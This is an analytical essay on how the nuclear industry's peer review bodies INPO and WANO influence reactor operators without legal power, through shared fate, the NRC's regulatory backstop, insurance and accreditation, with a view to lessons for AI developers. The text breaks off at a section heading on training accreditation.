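# Sanctions and incentives behind nuclear industry peer review, and which of them AI developers could copy

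## What INPO and WANO are and how a plant evaluation works

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a non-profit company in Atlanta through which the operators of American nuclear power plants inspect one another. Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), also a private body, does the same kind of work worldwide. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that INPO "has no legal authority over the nuclear utilities". The power to fine a company or take away its licence belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants.

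INPO's teams nevertheless examine how a company runs its plant in more depth than the regulator's do. In the early 1980s the NRC sent teams of six to ten experienced inspectors to carry out special inspections of plant management. NRC staff who worked on them told GAO that INPO's evaluations were similar but "more comprehensive", and the NRC cut these inspections from ten in 1981 to three to six a year. Public Citizen, a campaign group critical of nuclear power, later compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues that INPO had raised in all eight areas INPO examined.

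The NRC, though, spends more hours inspecting. Two of its inspectors work permanently at each plant, and Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts the basic inspection programme at thousands of hours for each reactor. An INPO team of twenty that spends two forty-hour weeks on site puts in about 1,600 hours and doesn't return for a couple of years. But while the NRC checks whether a plant complies with federal rules, INPO judges it against standards that often exceed those rules and also examines matters such as leadership and the conduct of the head office.

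No operator has ever left INPO, and plants respond to its findings with written plans to fix the problems. The question here is why they do so when INPO can't force them to. The answer matters for AI too, because if the companies that train the most capable AI models formed an association to review one another's safety, it would also start with no legal power over its members.

### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

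At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, but the control room instruments showed it closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. They worried about overfilling another part of the system and cut back the emergency water, and the core overheated and partly melted. The radiation did little harm, but the damage to public trust was much larger. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* gives an average extra dose of about 1 millirem for the two million people in the area, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

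The US president appointed a commission of twelve under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It traced the accident mainly to "people-related problems and not equipment problems", as Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* reported. If the trouble lay in training, management and attitudes, better rules for equipment would not fix it, and a company could obey every regulation and still run a plant badly. In its final report, delivered on 30 October, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) therefore told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", with independent evaluations to see whether plants met them. In the same recommendation, it assumed that a regulator would also set strict standards.

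INPO's founding date is December 1979, two months after the commission's report. But the report already mentions a "recently created" INPO, so the utilities had started creating it before they received the commission's advice.

INPO has grown slowly since then, while mergers have reduced its membership. In 2007 it had 27 members and a budget of $81.6 million. By January 2025, according to its own account in NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, it had 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, or about $5 million per member. Most of the money comes from dues, which rise with the number of sites and reactors a member has. INPO has about 305 permanent staff. Engineers and managers on loan from the industry, usually for 18 to 24 months, bring the total to about 375, and INPO expected utilities to lend it another 650 people for short assignments during 2025.

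The chief executives of the member utilities hold nearly all the seats on INPO's board, so the people whose plants INPO inspects also set its budget. An advisory council of 10 to 15 outsiders reviews INPO's work but can only advise. The obvious worry is that INPO will be lenient with the utilities. Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, gave the industry's answer in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an interview with Gallier (2026), saying that the utility chiefs on the board "expect us to be demanding of their performance". Whether they have reason to want that depends on the sanctions and incentives (the "levers") that give an operator cause to act on a finding.

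WANO was founded ten years after INPO, in response to the Chernobyl accident. Its members run more than 400 reactors, and it works through regional centres. INPO operates the Atlanta centre, which covers the American plants and others in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The fullest outside description of an INPO inspection is in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. The commission considered INPO as a possible model for oil drillers and described how INPO inspected 66 sites at the time.

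A team has about twenty people. A third are INPO's permanent inspectors, a third are on long-term loan from the industry, and a third are peers whom other utilities lend for that one visit. The visiting peers may not come from the company under inspection, although according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the host also supplies a peer of its own and a senior industry executive joins as an adviser. The mix matters because a maintenance manager who is tempted to gloss over a backlog has to explain it to someone who does the same job at another plant. That peer also takes any good ideas home.

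The team spends two weeks reviewing data that the plant has sent ahead, then two weeks on site. It judges the plant against "performance objectives and criteria", broad statements of what an excellent plant looks like, which INPO writes together with the industry. In 2007 the team covered operations, maintenance, engineering, radiological protection, chemistry and training, plus subjects that cut across departments, such as equipment reliability and safety culture (whether people in the organisation put safety first). Inspectors watch control-room crews handle mock emergencies in a simulator and, where the timing allows, watch a start-up, a shutdown or a refuelling. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants to tick boxes. As a result, a plant can break no federal rule and still receive a series of findings.

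Back in Atlanta, the sub-teams take about a week to review and write up what they saw, and may spend another week going through it with INPO's president. The whole process takes five or six weeks.

INPO presents the results to the utility's chief executive in person at an exit meeting. It gives the plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5 and discusses the plant's safety culture. The team also shares impressions that it could not prove, which INPO describes as subjective and often intuitive, so that the utility can deal with a problem before it shows up in the plant's performance. A government inspector is less free to share such impressions because they may have to defend every finding in a hearing.

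The written report lists strengths and "areas for improvement". Place told Gallier that each area for improvement documents a gap in performance and its causes. The utility, rather than INPO, decides on the remedy. It replies with the specific steps it will take, and INPO prints those commitments in the final report. The next team checks whether the steps worked, so the utility is judged on its own commitments as well as on INPO's standards. Between evaluations, a plant that did badly gets closer attention and often help from other stations. INPO also posts lessons of general use on a private website for members, without naming the plant.

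### From periodic visits to constant monitoring

INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months in 1991 and once every 24 months by 2010. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, WANO moved to a peer review of every member once every four years, with a follow-up at the two-year point (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). American plants now follow that cycle. A WANO peer review, historically done by 18 to 25 people, replaces the old INPO evaluation. The follow-up is a "continuum site visit" by a basic team of four, which grows if the plant's performance gives cause for concern. Teams still come about every two years, but for a good plant the gap between full-scale inspections has grown from 17 months to four years.

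INPO has used data to monitor American plants continuously between evaluations since July 2014. Before then, nearly a dozen plants on average declined in performance within a few years of an evaluation, according to WANO (2017). With only periodic inspections, a plant could tidy itself up for the visit or deteriorate after it, and nobody outside would know for a year or more. Today each of INPO's monitoring leaders follows about six stations and sends their managers a summary of performance twice a quarter. INPO sorts stations by how much attention they need, and in January 2026 just under 70 per cent were in the category needing the least. WANO has begun similar monitoring worldwide, collecting about 60 indicators from each reactor every quarter (World Nuclear News, *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*).

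This probably catches decline sooner, but it also relies more on figures that the plants supply and sends fewer outsiders into plants with good records. The regulator is moving the same way. In March 2026 the NRC announced smaller and less frequent team inspections, while keeping its two resident inspectors at each plant.

### Who reads the report

INPO does not make its reports public. It argues that plant staff speak frankly only if they trust that nobody will use their words against the company, and that a utility facing publicity would defend itself and aim for the legal minimum. But secrecy also means that outsiders have to take much of INPO's effectiveness on trust.

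Utility chief executives and site managers see the results of INPO's evaluations, and so does an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). *Changing Business as Usual* states that only the executives and managers see them, but the same chapter describes NEIL's access. NEIL insures utilities against property damage and lost power. It is a mutual insurer, so the utilities it covers also own it and pay for one another's losses. Its members have authorised INPO to let it see their evaluations, which it uses in judging risk.

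The NRC also has restricted access to the evaluation reports. Under 1990 instructions that GAO described, its resident inspectors had to read each report at the plant and record that they had done so, but they could not keep it, copy it for colleagues or use it as a basis for regulatory action. If an INPO team finds a violation of federal rules that the utility must legally report, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it.

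INPO also briefs utility boards of directors on their plants' performance when the boards invite it. If a chief executive does not respond to INPO's concerns, INPO can take them to the board without an invitation. As a last resort, it can suspend the company's membership, which as of 2007 it had never needed to do.

James Ellis, a president of INPO, listed its sources of accountability on a slide, including numerical grades, follow-up, industry pressure and insurance rates. The table below adds sources from outside INPO. In the table, "shared fate" means that one firm's accident damages every firm in the industry, and a "regulatory backstop" is a government regulator that can impose by law what self-policing fails to achieve.

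| Lever | Who applies it | To whom | What the operator stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | The public and politicians, after an accident anywhere | Every operator | Public consent to nuclear power |
| Regulatory backstop | The NRC | The licence holder | Money in fines; permission to run the plant |
| Accreditation | An independent board that INPO convenes | The plant's training programmes | Formal approval of its training |
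| Confidential rating | INPO, in front of other chief executives | The utility's chief executive | Standing among peers |
| Insurance | NEIL | The insured utility | Lower premiums and, at the extreme, cover |
| Escalating pressure | INPO's chief executive, then the utility's own board | The management of a failing plant | Senior managers' jobs |
| Membership | INPO's board | The member company | Shared experience, expert help and easier access to insurance |

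## Why one operator's accident matters to all the others

American utilities set up INPO because each had come to fear an accident at another company's plant. Joseph Rees argues this in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews and was the first in-depth account of how the industry changed after Three Mile Island. He describes appalling safety practices before the accident, when each utility ran its reactors as it saw fit and didn't interfere with the others. Afterwards the utilities saw that the public and the government might respond to one company's failure by closing every plant, including the best-run ones.

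*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes, from Rees, what one utility chief told the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". John Selby, who ran the Consumers Power Company in Michigan, recalled that the nuclear option was "on trial, probably for its life", and that the urgency unified the industry.

The feeling was still there in 2010, when Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said in a Claims Journal report that "we sink or swim together". He also said he always knew what was going on at the company's two Cook reactors but was less clear about a pair of its coal-fired units. Part of the reason may be that an accident at one company's coal plant does not threaten other companies' coal plants, although a reactor would probably get a chairman's attention anyway.

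No American accident has closed the whole fleet, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did burden the other utilities. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) describes how the NRC inspected plants more closely and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events. Licensing also slowed and owners had to fit more safety equipment to existing plants, which *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell, 1992) attributes to the accident and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The accident can't explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors, since they began cancelling them in 1972 and placed their last order of that era in 1978, but it may explain why they did not start again.

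### The incentive in numbers

Fear of a neighbour's accident does not by itself make a company take more care at its own plant. To see why, suppose that a safety measure costs C dollars a year and lowers the yearly probability of a serious accident by Δp. An accident would cost the operator L dollars and would cost each of the n other firms S dollars. An operator that looks only at its own accounts pays for the measure when

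C < Δp × L

The industry as a whole gains from the measure whenever

C < Δp × (L + n × S)

Any measure whose cost falls between those two limits benefits the group overall, but costs the firm that has to buy it more than that firm gains.

In an invented example, a safety measure costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual probability of an accident by 0.001. An accident would cost the operator $5 billion and 49 other firms $200 million each. The measure would save the operator an expected $5 million a year (0.001 × $5 billion), which is less than it costs, so the operator doesn't adopt it. But the other firms would together lose $9.8 billion in an accident, so the measure would also save them an expected $9.8 million a year. The group as a whole would save $14.8 million a year, well above the cost.

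The 49 others therefore have a reason to make the operator pay. An incentive worth a little over $5 million a year would be enough, and together they could afford to spend up to $9.8 million a year on it. No single firm would do so, because each stands to gain only $200,000 a year and would prefer to let the other 48 bear the expense. A joint body that all of them fund through compulsory dues avoids this problem, and INPO is such a body.

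Every firm is also in the operator's position with its own plant, so it wants the other 49 to take care but would rather not spend the $10 million itself. A chief executive can therefore sincerely vote for strict inspections and then be slow to act on the findings at their own plant. This partly answers the worry that INPO's board will want lenient inspections, because leniency would be convenient for a director's own plant or plants but dangerous at all the others in the industry. But the same reasoning implies that shared fate gives companies much more motive to police one another than to comply themselves. To get compliance, the inspectors need a consequence that the individual company or its managers will feel, such as a bad grade in front of peers, a higher insurance premium or the loss of a job.

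Mergers narrow the gap if the $200 million loss falls on each plant rather than each firm, because a company that owns several of the 50 plants then bears more of the damage from an accident at any one of them. In the example, a company would need to own 26 plants before the measure paid for itself. American ownership has become more concentrated. Taylor and Wolak count 101 utilities with a stake in a nuclear plant at the end of 1991, and by 2012 ten utilities owned more than 70 per cent of capacity. Even so, no single owner would bear close to the whole industry's loss.

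Even an industry that policed itself perfectly would spend too little on safety from the public's point of view, because it would weigh only its own losses. In the example, the industry would benefit from spending up to $14.8 million a year to reduce the risk. If the accident also did $50 billion of uncompensated harm to people outside the industry, the same reduction would be worth up to $64.8 million a year. This gap is one argument for having a regulator as well.

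Rees would probably find the arithmetic too narrow. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, objected that economics concentrates on individuals rather than groups and has largely ignored self-regulation as a result. They gave weight to "industrial morality", a phrase Rees had already used as a chapter title in the book on INPO. On this view, an executive who has absorbed the industry's standards may spend the $10 million because not spending it would let the others down. Some executives surely think this way, but it is hard to tell how many, because their peers can also embarrass an executive who ignores the standards.

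### How much the other firms lose

The argument depends heavily on S, the loss to each firm that did nothing wrong. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured it in the American chemical industry. Chemical plants have accidents often enough for a researcher to count them, and the industry also had a catastrophe in December 1984, when a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King could therefore compare how investors reacted to ordinary accidents before and after Bhopal.

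They searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 for fires, explosions and leaks. They excluded Bhopal, accidents that hurt nobody, and accidents that coincided with other news about the company. That left 92 accidents. For each one, they looked at the share prices of other firms with chemical operations, from a sample of 735, over the next five days. They measured harm as the difference between each price and the one they would have expected from the movement of the whole stock market, given how closely that share had followed the market over roughly the previous year.

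An average accident injured three or four employees and reduced the value of the firm that had it by about 1.4 per cent. Before the Bhopal disaster, other firms with plants in the same line of business lost about 0.3 per cent after such an accident. The disaster more than tripled their loss, to about 1.1 per cent in the five years that followed. From 1990, after the industry had started a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, these other firms' loss was negligible.

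This is decent evidence that firms share a reputation and that a disaster makes sharing it more costly, but the exact figures are less certain. Only about 4 per cent of the observations come from before Bhopal, so the 0.3 per cent figure rests on a handful of accidents. Share prices also move for many other reasons, and the statistical models account for only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation. Barnett and King take no position on whether losses of this size drove the industry to organise, but they think fear of a much larger accident contributed.

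A shared reputation gives firms a reason to limit the public's reaction to accidents, which they can do with safer plants or with better public relations. Earlier studies had found that companies in the chemical programme cut their pollution no faster than other companies. Barnett and King suggest that the programme worked by getting companies to talk openly to their neighbours, so that an accident came as less of a shock, although they did not observe this directly. The nuclear industry has separated safety work from public relations to some extent. According to its 2007 report, INPO does no public, media or legislative work to promote nuclear power, because such work would undermine its objectivity and could endanger its non-profit status.

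Barnett and King cite a 1983 study by Hill and Schneeweis, which found that electric utility shares as a group lost value after the Three Mile Island accident.

### Fukushima and operators elsewhere

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 showed that the damage can cross borders. Its direct cost fell on the owner, Tokyo Electric. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics Post Fukushima*, a critical report hosted by an anti-nuclear group, estimates that cost at as much as $250 billion and describes the company as essentially bankrupt. The report also notes that the accident set off safety reviews around the world. The accident also hurt companies that had no part in running the plant. Taylor and Wolak point out that several European countries decided to give up nuclear power in response, which they treat as confirming the "hostage" remark.

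Other Japanese utilities had to rebuild parts of their plants. Three of the damaged reactors had released unfiltered gas, and the contamination forced about 100,000 people from their homes for the long term. According to Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation*, Japan now requires its utilities to install filters on every reactor containment, the strong structure around the reactor. European regulators began requiring such filters after Three Mile Island, so an American accident had already cost European operators money.

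Fukushima had milder consequences for American operators. The NRC's staff recommended filtered vents, at an estimated $15 million to $20 million per reactor, and the industry considered them too expensive. Blandford and May observe in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* that the worldwide trend towards expansion continued after the accident, with many developing countries planning rapid growth.

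The spillover was thus real but very uneven, because a foreign accident affected operators mostly through their own governments, which reacted differently to the same event. It is also hard to know how many of the European exits would have happened anyway, since some of those countries had argued about nuclear power for decades. The claim that one accident could close every plant is more plausible within a single country than worldwide.

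### When shared fate is strong and when it is weak

Shared fate is strongest when outsiders can't tell a careful operator from a careless one. Outsiders see little of what happens inside a plant, so they judge the company by the group it belongs to. Barnett and King quote an executive at the oil company Amoco who complained that the public had painted Amoco "with the same brush" as Exxon after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill. A single regulator has a similar effect even if its inspectors know which plants are good, because one rule for everybody is easier to administer than a separate rule for each company.

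A company also has more to lose from another operator's accident if it expects decades of income from its own reactors. With extended licences, most American reactors could run for almost 60 years, and their owners can't convert them to another fuel or move them to a country friendlier to nuclear power. A company that plans to close its last reactor in two years has much less to lose.

Taylor and Wolak add that the public must be able to do without the industry. A government can credibly threaten to shut nuclear reactors because other power stations can replace them, but it can't shut the banks. They argue that this is why financial firms had so little interest in restraining one another before the 2008 crisis. Bailouts presumably weakened that interest further. The contrast is somewhat overstated, however, because Wall Street had a long tradition, dating from before modern regulation, of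 acting together to prevent panics, with mixed success, as Zaring recalls in *Fateful Bankers*.

Bankruptcy limits the motive, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Once an accident is bad enough to destroy the company, further damage costs them nothing. In the formula, L stops rising at the value of the firm, however many people have to move. The same limit applies to S for the other companies.

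Competition in electricity markets can also make risk-taking more profitable. Under traditional price regulation, a utility recovered its reasonable costs and gained little by running a doubtful plant for an extra day. Many owners now sell their power at market prices. Taylor and Wolak put a reactor's running costs at about $15 per megawatt-hour and the usual market price at $50 to $60. In Texas in the summer of 2011, the price reached $3,000. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost $3 million an hour above its running costs, compared with about $40,000 in a normal hour. Four such hours would earn more than the $10 million that a year of care costs in the example above. On such a day, an owner with a worrying reading on a pump has a strong reason to wait until the evening to shut down.

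Taylor and Wolak's account of shared fate implies that one accident is enough to ruin the nuclear industry. They nevertheless consider an industry-wide catastrophe unlikely, because electricity prices differ by place and hour and would hardly ever tempt all owners to take risks at once. That is reassuring only if ruining the industry takes many accidents.

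## The federal regulator as threat and as partner

Shared fate gives nuclear companies a motive to police one another, but a weaker one to spend money on their own plants. The NRC strengthens both motives. It can respond to an accident or general sloppiness with new rules for every plant, which gives the companies another reason to want INPO to be strict. It can also fine or close a single plant, which gives that plant's managers a reason to act on INPO's findings before a federal inspector finds the same fault. The regulatory backstop argument is that INPO can do without legal powers because the NRC has them and might use them.

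The NRC can also reward good self-policing by inspecting less often, leaving some warnings to INPO and overlooking small faults that a plant finds on its own. But fewer federal inspections weaken the NRC's threat, because a plant that ignores INPO is then less likely to get caught.

### What the threat is worth

The NRC's strongest sanction is to keep a plant shut. At the ordinary prices given earlier, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $40,000 an hour above its running costs, so a year's closure would cost its owner about $350 million. The real loss would be larger, since the owner would still be paying most of the staff.

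In the last section's invented example, an operator needed an extra incentive of a little over $5 million a year before it would buy a $10 million safety measure. If the measure also lowered the yearly chance of a year-long shutdown by 1.5 percentage points, that reduction alone would be worth $5.25 million a year. The NRC therefore doesn't need to close plants often, as long as owners believe it might.

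The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has given plant owners reason to take the threat of a shutdown seriously. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* describes two later cases, the Salem plant in New Jersey and Millstone in Connecticut. Their owners closed them after violating NRC regulations, and the NRC would not allow a restart until the owners had addressed many long-standing safety problems. INPO was evaluating every American plant by then, but evidently neither its visits nor the NRC's routine inspections had been enough to get those problems fixed. Unlike INPO, the NRC could keep the reactors off until the work was done.

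### The agreement between the NRC and INPO

The two bodies divide their work under a memorandum of agreement that is not legally binding. They had revised it once by April 1982, according to NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. GAO gives the fullest public account of how the agreement works, covering its terms as of October 1988 and the instructions the NRC gave its inspectors in August 1990.

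Those terms and instructions set the limits on copying and use described earlier, and they require INPO to make sure that the NRC learns of serious violations. The NRC could monitor INPO's work, but it could not publish the evaluation reports without INPO's consent. Staff of the two bodies also met to exchange information. The NRC put the minutes in its public document room, and it could not use the meetings to get INPO's advice on policy.

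The inspectors' duty to read every report was new in 1990. A House subcommittee had complained that the NRC gave the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire its full-power licence without reviewing certain INPO reports. The NRC first replied that it didn't need to read every INPO report because utilities must already report significant safety problems to it. It then decided that reading them all would be prudent.

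The limits on use protect candour, but the NRC can still learn from the reports. An inspector who has read about a badly maintained pump knows where to look, and can act on what they see for themselves. If a report raises doubts about safety in the short term, the inspector should also get the agreement of the head of the NRC's regional office and ask the utility what it has done about the problem. NRC staff told GAO that this hardly ever mattered. They thought INPO's findings were very general and that the resident inspectors usually knew of the serious problems already.

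One later revision, which Andersen (2010) circulated for signature in *Updated Memorandum of Agreement Between the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, only changed the name of an INPO product. By 2022 the NRC was working under a version dated 20 December 2020, according to Lauren Nist's summary, for the NRC, of a meeting between the two bodies that year. The NRC's commissioners have since told their staff to consider whether the memorandum needs updating, but only after an assessment due in December 2028.

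### What the NRC left to INPO

Two members of the House of Representatives, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, suspected that the NRC was leaving its own job to INPO, and asked GAO to investigate. Between June 1990 and February 1991, GAO reviewed the NRC's files of INPO documents, read court cases and congressional hearings, and interviewed officials of both bodies. It found no evidence that the NRC was then relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC staff said they would use the evaluations in "rare instances" but could not give an example.

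That is only partly reassuring. Documents and interviews would show a formal policy of relying on INPO if one existed, but they probably wouldn't show that an inspector spent less time on maintenance because INPO's team had just reviewed it.

GAO did find that the NRC had earlier cut one kind of inspection because of INPO, the special team inspections of plant management. These were a small share of the NRC's work, peaking at ten a year when it carried out roughly 6,000 other inspections annually. But one of their purposes was to judge INPO's effectiveness, so by cutting them the NRC also gave up part of its check on an organization it had begun to trust.

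The NRC later dropped these inspections for a reason unrelated to INPO. Equipment failures and operator errors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio disabled its feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators. One of the special teams had inspected the plant in the summer of 1984, but its review of management had not revealed how badly the equipment might fail. The NRC replaced the teams with inspections that followed a single safety system from design to testing. This suggests that a regulator gains more by checking what peer reviewers are likely to miss than by repeating their work.

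The NRC also left some warnings to INPO. When a fault at one plant might exist at others, the NRC sends operators an information notice, which the public can read. It was issuing about 90 a year. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry, so INPO's work replaced roughly one notice in sixteen. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about wrongly adjusted relief valves and dropped it when INPO sent out a report on the same valves.

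The NRC explained in an early letter why it made sense to share this work. American plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, which were expensive for any one utility to sort, so INPO had set up a central network to do it. When the NRC held back a notice, operators lost nothing because they had INPO's warning. The public could not see that warning, which was confidential, although the utilities' own reports of such events to the NRC are public. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even if INPO had already issued a warning.

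Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports from 1992 and 1993 with the NRC's assessments. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group found that the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO identified. INPO listed 35 problems with training and qualifications, and the NRC addressed 13. An NRC spokesman, William Beecher, replied that INPO would be expected to list more problems because it looks at matters beyond the safety issues the NRC regulates. Public Citizen answered that poor training is a safety issue because it affects what operators do in an emergency.

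Both had a point. INPO's standards go beyond the law, so it would find more problems than the NRC even if federal inspectors missed nothing. The count doesn't show how many of the other 22 training problems broke a rule, or whether inspectors saw them and thought them too small to publish. Public Citizen also refused to explain how it got the confidential reports, and the newspaper could not confirm that they were genuine. If they were, the comparison still suggests that many of INPO's findings had no visible effect on the NRC's public record, even though NRC inspectors could read them. An operator could then fail to act on such a finding without much fear that the NRC would intervene.

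### The inspection cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC has recently moved to reduce its oversight much further. Congress directed it in the 2024 ADVANCE Act to make its oversight more efficient, and the president ordered it in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. In February 2026 the agency's executive director for operations, Michael King, proposed cutting direct inspection hours by 38 per cent (*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, 2026). This would reduce the baseline programme at a typical two-reactor site from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250. The 38 per cent includes savings made in 2025 and cuts to security inspections, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

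Even after the cut, the NRC would spend more hours a year on inspection than INPO does. A peer-review team that spends 1,600 hours on site once every four years averages 400 hours a year, not counting the small follow-up visit.

King based the case on plant performance. Since 2000, the yearly number of events that brought a reactor significantly closer to an accident had fallen by about 60 per cent, and emergency shutdowns had roughly halved. King attributed this to changes such as better maintenance and extra safety equipment. But plants achieved this record under heavier inspection. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell pointed out that inspection had peaked at nearly 2,400 hours per site between 2007 and 2012. The figures are fair evidence that plants have become safer, but they can't show that plants will stay as safe with a third less inspection.

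Ho Nieh, who now chairs the NRC, has relied more openly on the industry's own efforts. *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (Nieh, 2025), written for a vote on an earlier set of changes, argued that the NRC already knew enough about safety culture at the plants, partly because of information from industry organisations that "more closely monitor" it. Nieh cited this monitoring and the agency's few specialists in the field as reasons not to look for more objective ways to measure safety culture. GAO had found no such reliance on the industry in 1991. In April 2026 Nieh told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

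One of the earlier changes directly rewarded self-policing. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records a January 2026 decision that a problem of low safety significance no longer counts towards heavier oversight if the operator finds it before federal inspectors do. The NRC still checks that the operator has fixed it. This is about as close as the NRC comes to rewarding peer review, because an operator that promptly follows up INPO's criticisms has a better chance of avoiding extra inspections.

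The commissioners approved King's plan on 25 March 2026, with amendments that *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) lists. King had wanted to abolish the team inspection that checks whether a plant finds and corrects its own problems, because inspectors had found nothing above the lowest grade of significance in ten years. The commissioners kept the inspection, but a smaller team will do it once every three years. Commissioner David Wright argued that outsiders bring a fresh view of a plant's records (*Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*), which is also the argument for peer review.

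The Commission cut engineering inspections more deeply than King had proposed, scheduling the 175-hour inspection every three years instead of every year. Crowell had wanted a thorough review before any such reduction. Commissioner Matthew Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, noted that recent engineering inspections had found poor maintenance and gaps in testing that could have made plants less safe.

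The commissioners also raised the threshold for recording a fault. Plants must still correct smaller faults, but some will now appear only in their own files. Marzano concluded that the changes amount to "greater reliance on licensees" and asked for the review of the agreement with INPO. Crowell thought INPO's work complements federal inspection and should not replace it.

Some NRC staff made the same objection. One told CNN that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. The NRC (2026) also reported that one of its inspections found a "chilled work environment" at the nuclear company Holtec, meaning workers were reluctant to raise safety concerns. So federal inspectors can still learn about safety culture from their own inspections.

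In early April the NRC's commissioners voted to stop leading the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). By 2028 operators will run the drills and the NRC will watch. In Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, Edwin Lyman, a long-standing critic of the industry, compared the new drills to professional wrestling. The comparison is harsh, but operators who design their own tests do have a reason to make them easy to pass. Peer review avoids this problem by bringing in people from other companies.

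Bigger changes are still only proposals. In September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules for both existing and new plants, according to gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. A week later, a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight, and asked it to justify each change.

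### Does reliance on INPO weaken the threat?

In a simple model, an operator that neglects a problem has an expected yearly loss of q × F, where q is the yearly chance that the NRC catches the problem and F is what the operator loses if that happens. The cuts don't change F, since the NRC can still close a plant, but they probably lower q. Suppose that ignoring INPO carries a 2 per cent yearly chance of a shutdown costing $350 million. The expected loss is then $7 million a year, enough to close the $5 million gap in the example. If q fell by 38 per cent along with the inspection hours, the expected loss would be about $4.3 million a year, and the operator would be better off ignoring INPO.

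Detection needn't fall that far. The NRC tried to cut the inspections that found least, and it is keeping two resident inspectors at each plant. Detection is likely to fall most for hidden faults in design and equipment, which inspectors often miss on daily walks around a plant. Operators also can't be sure what an inspector will notice, and a manager who fears losing a year's output may not calculate the risk so precisely.

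Lighter inspection could even strengthen the regulator's threat if badly run plants stood to lose it. Herrera's memo allows the staff to restore inspections if safety declines significantly. But the basic cut applies to good and bad plants alike, so no operator has to earn it. The NRC does send extra inspectors to plants with worse findings, but in the earlier set of changes Nieh voted to stop several low-significance findings from adding up to a higher level of oversight. Operators can now get lighter inspection more easily and are less likely to lose it, so it gives them less incentive to run their plants well.

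The NRC also needs staff to send back. Crowell told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The commissioners also want regional inspectors to be able to help license new reactors. Crowell doubted that technical staff can switch between these jobs easily, and recalled that before Three Mile Island the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the existing ones.

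In the 1980s, the NRC cut its special team inspections because of INPO and still ordered Peach Bottom to close five years later, so a regulator can rely partly on peer review and remain a credible threat. But that cut removed only a handful of inspections out of thousands, while the present one removes more than a third of the basic inspection hours at every site. Nobody yet knows how American operators will treat INPO's findings when the NRC inspects this much less.

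New reactor companies may be harder to bring into peer review, because they have no long history with INPO. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

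## Accreditation of training programmes

The NRC has openly relied on the industry's own judgement of staff training since 1985. A board that INPO convenes decides whether to accredit a plant's training programmes, and the NRC accepts accreditation as evidence that the plant meets federal training rules. This gives accreditation a more direct legal effect than any other part of INPO's work. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency "has delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak, to INPO" in this area.

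### From self-evaluation to the Board's decision

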